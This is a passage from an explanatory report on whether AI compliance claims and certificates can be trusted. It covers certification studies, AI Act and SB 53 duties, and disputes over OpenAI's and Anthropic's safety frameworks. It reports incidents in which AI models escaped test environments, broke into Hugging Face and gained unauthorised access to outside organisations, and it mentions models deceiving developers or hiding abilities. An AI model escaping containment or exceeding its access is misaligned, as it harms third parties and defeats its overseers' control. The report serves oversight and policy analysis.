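Some of the Act's requirements are also clear enough to test without a standard. A system that can't record any events fails Article 12, on logging, whatever details the final standard adds. A vendor with no technical documentation can't truthfully claim to meet Article 11, which requires it.

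Calling a product "compliant" before the standards exist isn't always misleading, because the standards are voluntary. But customers may assume that the vendor measured its product against something official, and knowing that the vendor set its own pass mark could easily affect their decision to buy. An advertisement that leaves this out may mislead a small employer that doesn't know how the Act works.

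Claims about the future are easier to defend. Fleischaker notes that statements about plans may carry a different risk from present-tense claims, which need evidence that already exists. "We plan to comply by December 2027" is honest if the vendor has a realistic plan and is following it. "Ready" is harder to classify, because customers may think it describes the product today. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for US advertisers, has criticised companies for the related fault of advertising AI features as available before their release.

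Each new standard will make some claims easier to check. An auditor can already check a vendor's claim to follow EN 18286 against each clause of the standard. Once the Commission cites a standard on accuracy, buyers may assume that "compliant" refers to that standard. If they do, and the product would fail it, a claim the vendor has left online could become misleading even though it was defensible in 2026 and its wording hasn't changed.

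## Do self-declarations and certificates predict compliance?

A compliance claim can be lawful and still be weak evidence about the product. Nobody can measure how many AI vendors' claims about the high-risk requirements are true, because those requirements don't apply yet. But researchers have compared claims with conduct in other fields, including data protection, software licensing, hiring and industrial pollution. Most found that unchecked claims, and certificates from bodies that checked little, were poor guides to what companies did.

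### When does a label tell buyers anything?

A label informs buyers only if companies that don't deserve it find it harder to get. The economist Michael Spence made this argument about education in 1973, saying that a degree can show employers that someone is able if less able people find it harder to get one.

Suppose 100 vendors each sell a hiring tool. Sixty of the tools are good and 40 are poor, and buyers can't tell them apart. A compliance label brings a vendor €50,000 in extra sales. If getting the label takes only a €1,200 fee and a questionnaire, all 100 vendors will get it. A buyer who sees the label then still knows only that the tool has a 60% chance of being good.

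Now suppose the certifier tests each tool for a fee of €10,000. Good vendors pay and pass. A poor vendor would first have to spend €60,000 on improving its tool, so it would pay €70,000 in total for a label worth €50,000. Poor vendors therefore don't apply, and every labelled tool is good. The test makes this label informative, not the higher fee. If the certifier charged €40,000 for the questionnaire, all 100 vendors would still buy the label.

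A label can even mislead. Good vendors with famous names may not need one, while poor vendors may be keen to look respectable.

| Type of label | Good vendors with it (of 60) | Poor vendors with it (of 40) | Chance that a labelled tool is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Real test | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| Questionnaire that attracts mainly poor vendors | 24 | 32 | 43% |

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

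P(good | label) = P(label | good) × P(good) ÷ [P(label | good) × P(good) + P(label | poor) × P(poor)]

For the last row of the table, this gives 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4), or 0.43. The label should raise a buyer's confidence only if good vendors get it more often than poor ones. Researchers can test this by checking whether labelled companies behave better than unlabelled ones.

### Claims that cost almost nothing

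Safe Harbor, the predecessor of Privacy Shield, let American companies receive personal data from the EU if they certified themselves to the US Department of Commerce each year. In 2008, the Australian consultancy Galexia compared companies' websites with the department's list and found 206 companies that claimed to be members but were not. Galexia judged that only 348 of the 1,109 current members met even the basic rules on enforcement, which included giving customers an independent way to resolve disputes.

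The false membership claims are the firmer finding because anyone could check them against the list, whereas the second figure depends on Galexia's reading of the rules. Neither figure measures how the companies handled personal data, and a company that forgot to renew its membership could still have treated the data properly.

Developers of AI models and datasets make a similar unchecked claim when they label their work with a permissive licence. The common permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD) let anyone reuse the work as long as copies keep the licence text and the copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether works with these labels contained both.

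They began with the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, in August 2025. They kept models whose training datasets they could identify and traced them into applications on GitHub, a website for sharing software. Where the dataset, the model and the application all had permissive labels, they used software to search each one for the two texts.

| Type of work | Number checked | Full licence text | Licence text and copyright notice |
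|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better. Jewitt and colleagues examined 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most followed verified organisations on Hugging Face, and only seven had both texts. Only about 6% of the applications built on models with both texts kept the model's copyright notice.

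These developers were probably not trying to deceive anyone. A developer who picks "MIT" from a menu almost certainly wants others to use the model, and adding the missing file takes a minute. But Hugging Face does not enforce its policy on licence files, and its users tend to treat the label as enough. On GitHub, by contrast, developers habitually include the file. So even when a claim is sincere and compliance is easy, most people may still not comply if nobody checks.

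The audit covered three licences and only works whose history could be traced. Just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face list their training data, and the rest may be better or worse documented. The search software looked only in files with likely names, but a test against full searches suggested that it found about 94% of what was there, so it can't have missed enough to explain the result. Jewitt and colleagues are not lawyers, and they leave open whether any particular reuse breaks the law.

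### What happened under New York City's hiring law?

New York City has regulated automated hiring tools since July 2023 through Local Law 144. An employer that uses an automated tool to make or substantially assist hiring or promotion decisions must hire an independent auditor each year to test the tool for differences by sex and race. The employer must also publish the results and notify applicants.

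The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same CV-ranking software, and only one would need an audit.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers in October and November 2023, as job applicants would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and contacted the employers. In total, they found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%).

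The 95% of employers with no published report did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't apply, or may have commissioned an audit and kept it private. Outsiders can count the employers that visibly comply but can't identify those that don't comply, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

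The published audits looked reassuring. They report impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8.

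Auditors interviewed for a companion study, however, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. Several said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers have a reason to hide bad results, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help rejected applicants win a discrimination case that costs much more than the city's fines of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

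The published audits are probably more favorable than the unpublished ones, though the evidence for this is indirect. The sample also consisted mainly of employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, and companies that hire for warehouses or shops may behave differently. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) could find only 44 public audit reports by early November 2024, 16 months after the law took effect.

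The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17. The city's complaint line also sent 75% of the staff's test calls to the wrong place.

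The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted in 100 Percent Bronx's *New Yorkers Deserve a Transparent Hiring Process When Artificial Intelligence Is Used* (2025), adds that the city had particular trouble finding violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI. The city promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

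The EU AI Act partly avoids New York's problem, because its public register will include tools that vendors consider exempt. But it won't include tools that vendors believe are not on the high-risk list at all, and outsiders again won't be able to tell whether those vendors are right.

### Do paid certificates do better?

TRUSTe ran the best-known privacy seal for websites in the 2000s. Websites paid for the seal, and the law or the credit card companies already demanded much of what it required. Edelman asked whether certified websites treated visitors better.

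According to Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, 5.4% of sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest, in a sample of more than 500,000 popular websites. The evidence came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software tested websites. The software gave each registration form a new email address and counted the messages that followed. One certified site, which offered "free" gifts, led to 485 emails a week. The software also installed programs from the sites on isolated test computers and looked for spyware.

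TRUSTe (2006) replied that its process was rigorous. It said that, on average, 12% of applicants failed, and that every certified website had to change something before it received the seal. Both sides could be right, because the required change might be a new sentence in the privacy policy. TRUSTe was much less strict after certification. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a website to change anything.

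Nearly 95% of the certified websites were fine, so having the seal did not prove bad conduct. SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware rather than TRUSTe's own criteria, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Websites that collect email addresses have more use for a privacy seal and more chances to send junk mail, which could explain some of the gap between certified and uncertified websites. But the gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial websites.

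A rival seal, BBBOnLine, had somewhat stricter requirements, and the websites it certified were modestly safer than uncertified ones. This suggests the problem was weak checking rather than seals themselves.

The second comparison involves children's apps. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) restricts the data that companies may collect from children under 13, and the FTC approves industry programmes that certify apps. *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?* (Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues, 2018) analysed 5,855 of the most popular free Android apps for children, using software that recorded how each app handled data. More than half were potentially breaking the law, mainly because of third-party components.

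Nazerian (2018), in *Why Some Children's Apps Might Not Be as Safe as You Think*, reports that the 237 certified apps in the sample did little better than the others and in some cases seemed less secure. Certified apps may differ from uncertified ones in other ways, and the violations were potential, not proven. Still, the FTC had approved the certifiers, so its approval did not guarantee that they checked apps well. The certifiers could have run similar software to see what data the apps sent.

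### The Gujarat experiment

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat changed certifiers' incentives, so it can show the effect of better incentives in a way that the comparisons above can't. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to commission an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state regulator.

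The factories chose and paid their auditors. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its licence, but the regulator did little to check reports. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories reported paying about 24,000, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. They took all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules:

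- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the re-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

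The other factories kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at a sample of these factories without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the engineers' measurements under both systems.

The results for particles in chimney smoke show how auditors falsified reports. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where factories chose their auditors, the auditors' reports put 7% of readings above the limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Most of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, so they passed without looking suspiciously low.

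| Particle readings at 75–100% of the legal limit | Factory chose its auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the engineers' re-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut that share by roughly 80%, to about 5%, but some false reports remained, as the table shows.

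Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at factories the researchers had assigned to them than at factories that had hired them directly. This difference can't be due to better auditors joining the new system, because the same firms reported differently when someone other than the factory chose and paid them.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories again. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution. The effect on air pollution was small enough to be due to chance, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose.

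The regulator's penalties help explain this pattern. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off a factory's electricity and water in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was just over the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit. The dirtiest factories had the most to fear from an honest report and were the ones that cut their pollution, while factories slightly over the limit had little reason to change.

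The finding about reports is stronger than the one about pollution, because a few extremely dirty factories account for much of the drop in pollution. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue that the extreme readings were real, citing those factories' long records of violations.

The trial also tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus mattered. The trial lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might have learned to collude with the engineers. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the extra costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300.

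### Do buyers believe labels?

Weak labels do more harm when buyers rely on them. In 2023, Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people about certification labels for AI and surveyed 302 others. In the survey, labels increased people's trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, especially when the stakes were high. The interviews suggested that labels could ease worries about data protection more easily than worries about model performance.

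*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment services, calls the evidence on labels mixed. It cites a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect, and an older one in which participants may not have understood what the label meant. It also cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used such services called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. People who say this in a survey may still pay little attention to certificates when they choose.

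Interviewees in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) were divided on self-certification. One wanted a central body to award labels so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label". Some feared that technical figures on a label would overwhelm ordinary users.

Sales are better evidence of a seal's effect than surveys. Edelman cites research on price comparison websites which found that merchants with seals charged more without losing customers. Website owners can also show a seal to some visitors, hide it from others, and compare sales. Hundreds of firms kept renewing TRUSTe's seal, so they probably thought it worked. Edelman suggests that a poor seal can survive because some customers are naive and others are slow to learn that its quality has fallen.

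A laboratory experiment suggests that using a product can correct a false impression of it. For *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), von Felten, Müller and Schöning gave 28 students the same ordinary computer mouse three times and twice told them that AI was assisting it. The students expected to do better with "AI" but did no better, and after using the mouse they didn't rate it as easier to use. The study was small and tested a marketing label, not a compliance label.

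An employer that buys a CV-ranking tool may never get such a correction, because it doesn't see how rejected applicants would have done in the job. None of these studies tested professional buyers. Those buyers can ask for more evidence, though the Delve case suggests that some don't.

### Which findings apply to AI products?

The findings about weak checks should apply to AI, because they depend on incentives rather than the type of product. If a private certifier asks only for documents, a careless vendor can get the badge almost as easily as a careful one. The Pentagon's experience with contractors' security and the failures of GDPR consent pop-ups suggest the same.

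Two of Gujarat's reforms could also work for AI, and neither requires a standard. Under the AI Act, providers choose and pay their notified bodies, much as the factories chose and paid their auditors. Lawmakers could instead have an authority assign notified bodies and pay them from a common fund, and private certifiers could voluntarily adopt a similar arrangement.

The re-checks are harder to copy, because they depended on a measurable quantity. Two teams measured the same pollutant in the same way, and the law set a limit. Many of the AI Act's requirements have a part that someone could measure and a part that remains a matter of judgement:

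| Requirement for a CV-ranking tool | What a second assessor could measure | What remains a judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Whether the tool records a given event | Which events it needs to record |
| Data quality | The share of women in the training data | Whether the data suit the intended use |
| Accuracy | The tool's score on a given test | Whether the test and the score are good enough |
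| Human oversight | How often recruiters depart from the ranking | Whether they had enough time and authority to do so |

A software vendor's test results are easier to re-check than a factory's emissions, which vary from day to day. A second assessor can run the same version of a CV-ranking model on the same data and should get almost the same scores. An authority could therefore catch a vendor that had invented its results, even without a standard on accuracy. It would find it harder to judge whether the vendor had chosen the right test and pass mark, a choice the emotion recognition study also had to make without a standard.

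Better audits may also do little to improve products if vendors face no consequences for a bad result. In Gujarat, the factories that faced severe penalties cut their pollution, and the rest mostly did not. Until the high-risk duties apply, AI vendors' main reason to fix a fault found in an audit is that customers might see the report.

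## What do frontier AI developers declare about their own compliance?

Developers of general-purpose AI models have had duties under the AI Act since 2 August 2025, while hiring vendors have until December 2027. No harmonised standard covers the developers' duties, so companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have to interpret broad rules themselves, as vendors of CV-ranking software do. They also largely report on their own compliance.

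### The duties for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Only the summary has to be made public.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) lists these risks, which include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss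 of human control. The Act doesn't specify how much of each risk is acceptable or which tests a developer must run.

### What does signing the code of practice mean?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is the EU's substitute for a standard. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

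Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, saying the code restricts innovation. Large Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. All of these companies still have to obey the Act if they offer models in the EU.

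Following the code is weaker evidence in law than following a cited standard. Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and concludes that the risk is acceptable. If it followed a cited standard, the AI Office would have to disprove conformity. If it followed the code, it is using an officially recognised method but still has to persuade the AI Office that it applied the method properly. A developer that has not signed the code must first show that its own method is adequate.

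However, Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. It is therefore useful for a developer to state truthfully that it has signed the code, but signing is a promise to comply, not evidence that the developer has done so.

The code also leaves much open to interpretation. Its Commitment 8 requires developers to make particular people responsible for systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is an entire report on what that commitment means, with a legal analysis and a checklist.

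Each developer writes the central document itself, which the code calls a Safety and Security Framework. This is a type of frontier safety framework, a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy, Google a Frontier Safety Framework and xAI a Risk Management Framework. Most of these began as voluntary documents, and the major American developers promised governments at a 2024 summit in Seoul that they would follow them.

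### What has the AI Office done since August 2026?

For the first year, nobody could enforce the duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model directly. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Office can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code. An implementing regulation on EUR-Lex sets out the procedure for access and fines. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU.

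Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. A misleading answer to a request can bring a fine even if the model breaks no rule, so developers have reason to be more careful with these answers than with a blog post.

Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. A week later the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations.

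One of the AI Office's questions was whether developers run models in environments the models cannot break out of. Two incidents in the summer made its questions urgent. OpenAI disclosed in July that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

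Some lawyers argue that these incidents fall outside the Act, which exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That argument seems stronger for OpenAI's unreleased model than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released by the time it disclosed the break-in.

In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The newsletter also covers an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' self-declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. As of early December, no fine or formal proceeding against a developer appears to have followed.

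### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that SB 53 left out SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. It also left out annual outside audits.

The main duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. According to the National Law Review, they must review the framework every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. They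 must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks either. "Materially" means that the falsehood has to matter. The ban does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

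A large developer can therefore break the law in two ways. If it skips a test it promised, it has failed to follow its framework, even if it admits this. If it also tells the public that it ran the test, it has made a false statement. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025) lists both as grounds for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Since employees are most likely to know about a skipped test, *SB 53* forbids developers from punishing certain staff who report violations or using contracts to silence them.

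Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended version is due to apply from 1 January 2027. It gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. Illinois has passed a comparable law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

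| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who writes the detailed safety rules | The developer, guided by the code if it signed | The developer | The developer |
| Who enforces | The Commission's AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

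Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, probably because the law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death or injury. In August, OpenAI called for a stronger law, though it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules could also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening its competitors.

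The public will learn little from the incident reports for now. ZwillGen explains that California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary from January 2027, but only in anonymised form.

### When a company's own rules are the measure of its honesty

Under these laws, what a developer can truthfully say about its compliance depends partly on what it has promised. Two companies could run the same tests and release equally dangerous models, and only the one that had promised more would be in breach.

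The argument for this design is that nobody knows the right rules yet. According to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they fix them too early, but serious harm may come first if they wait. Developers have much of the expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own methods and makes them disclose the evidence, which lawmakers can use to write better rules later. Singer and colleagues call this approach "trust but verify" and accept that California still has to strengthen the means of verification.

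The argument against specific commitments is that vague ones are easier to keep. In August 2025, xAI published a framework with an unusually clear rule that it would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could catch this only because xAI had published a number. A promise to take "appropriate steps to promote honesty" would have given them nothing to check the score against, and it would carry less legal risk under SB 53, which was not yet in force at the time.

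Writing for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety promises and campaigns for stricter rules, Gallagher reports that Anthropic did not submit its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy under SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate and much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines levels of risk but ties no binding safeguards to them. The law therefore obliges Anthropic to follow the less demanding of the two documents. The scaling policy still has some legal weight, because a false statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could break the law whichever document it concerns.

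Critics want the law to set a minimum. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests standards that draw on the industry's best practices and include minimum safety measures. Gallagher points to accounting, where an independent board writes the rules and a regulator oversees it. The comparison is limited because accountants largely agree on how to count a company's cash, while researchers do not agree on how to measure whether a model can work alone for days.

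Immature testing methods are a good reason to let developers choose their own tests, but not to let them leave out what they will do if a model fails one. A law could require every framework to include a test, a threshold and a consequence, while letting developers choose all three.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute under SB 53 was about how to read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the framework's "High" category for cybersecurity risk, which means it could help someone cause significant damage.

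The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. It interpreted the framework as requiring extra safeguards against misalignment at a High rating, for example against a model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and said OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

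| Point in dispute | Midas Project | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When are the extra safeguards required? | At a High cybersecurity rating | At a High rating "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy |
| Can the model work alone for long periods? | OpenAI can't rule it out, since an earlier model already led tests of autonomous work | Indirect tests and its internal experts found that it can't |
| Was the wording clear? | Even if it was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release | It was ambiguous, and the model's safety report clarifies it |

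OpenAI's weakest point is the timing, because it published its clarification together with the model, when the stricter reading would have been inconvenient. It also admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, the condition on which its defence depends. The introduction to its safety report is misleading if read alone. According to Gallagher, OpenAI says there that it is "activating associated safeguards", but concedes on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

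An ambiguous rule can have more than one reasonable reading, and SB 53 protects reasonable statements made in good faith. To show that OpenAI's statement of compliance was unlawful, California would probably have to prove that no careful reader could share OpenAI's interpretation. Two outside commentators, Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz, think the wording was unambiguous. Their view supports the Midas Project's case but doesn't settle it. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have followed.

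Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. A developer may choose its own plan and change it, as long as it follows the plan and tells the truth about it. OpenAI could have amended the sentence in its plan a week before the release and avoided the dispute.

The break-in at Hugging Face reopened the dispute in July. The models had worked on their own for days, so Johnston asked where the safeguards for long-range autonomy were now. The break-in weakens OpenAI's February defence if it is applied to these newer models, but it doesn't prove that the February statement was false, because that statement was about different, less capable models.

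Several experts also told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*, that the models seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest category. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The category covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from only a general goal. Johnston thought the models fitted a plain reading of the definition but acknowledged a loophole. The framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones the models used may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer the question but promised a technical report.

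OpenAI has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports tests that support the rating. If OpenAI's promise to halt development still stands as it did in July, the company is again the first to judge whether it has kept that promise.

### Anthropic's statement to investors

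Anthropic, by contrast, has declared that it reached a danger threshold in its own safety policy. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the document an American company files with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. On 10 November it stated in an amended version that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. This threshold concerns AI that speeds up the development of further AI, which could leave people less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour.

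The policy's threshold applies whether the speed-up is observed or expected. According to the filing, Anthropic relied on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. So the statement can be true even if today's models speed up research only a little. Investors would be wrong to read it as a report on current models, though the filing does disclose what the statement is based on.

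A forecast is also hard to check, because nobody can yet compare an expectation about future models with the facts. An outsider can only ask whether Anthropic really held that expectation and had good grounds for it. If Anthropic had instead said that its current models had doubled the speed of research, an outsider with access could have compared that claim with internal records. The independent evaluator METR had published its own estimate from such data five days earlier.

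Anthropic's admission of a severe risk is more believable because companies usually don't want to make such admissions. A company that hides a serious risk from investors can also face lawsuits, which gives it a reason to disclose. But the statement also suggests rapid progress, which attracts people who buy shares in AI companies, so making it could benefit Anthropic.

It also had milder consequences for Anthropic than it would have had a year earlier. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy tied each level of capability to safeguards, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, though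 he does not believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

In Karnofsky's account, a strict promise to pause gives a developer a strong reason not to see the danger. A weaker promise lets the developer be more candid about the danger but requires it to do less about it. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies more on regular risk reports and outside review of them.

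### Do developers keep their promises?

Few studies have scored developers against what they promised. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The scores were based only on public information, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also score zero. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence of poor disclosure than of broken promises.

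The Midas Project's Watchtower website records changes to developers' policies and alleged violations of them. It covers OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google. Gallagher says Google pointed to tests of an older Gemini model when it released what seems to have been a new one. A list of alleged violations can show that developers sometimes depart from their frameworks, but not how often they follow them. The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Gallagher cites, found that outside assessments of compliance with the frameworks were still limited.

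A developer could also comply fully with a poor framework. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The paper calculated that a company could score about 50% by adopting the best practices already in the other frameworks. Immature methods therefore can't explain all of the weakness, because competitors had already written down better practices.

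## What do outside assessments add to a frontier developer's own statements?

Frontier developers decide most of what the public learns about their safety, but some now let outsiders read internal documents, question staff and test unreleased models. METR, a Californian nonprofit, does much of this work. It studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems, and in autumn 2026 it published several assessments of Anthropic. It broadly agreed with Anthropic's risk ratings but found the arguments for them less convincing than Anthropic did. It also found that one public statement should have been more informative.

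### Was the risk from misaligned models low?

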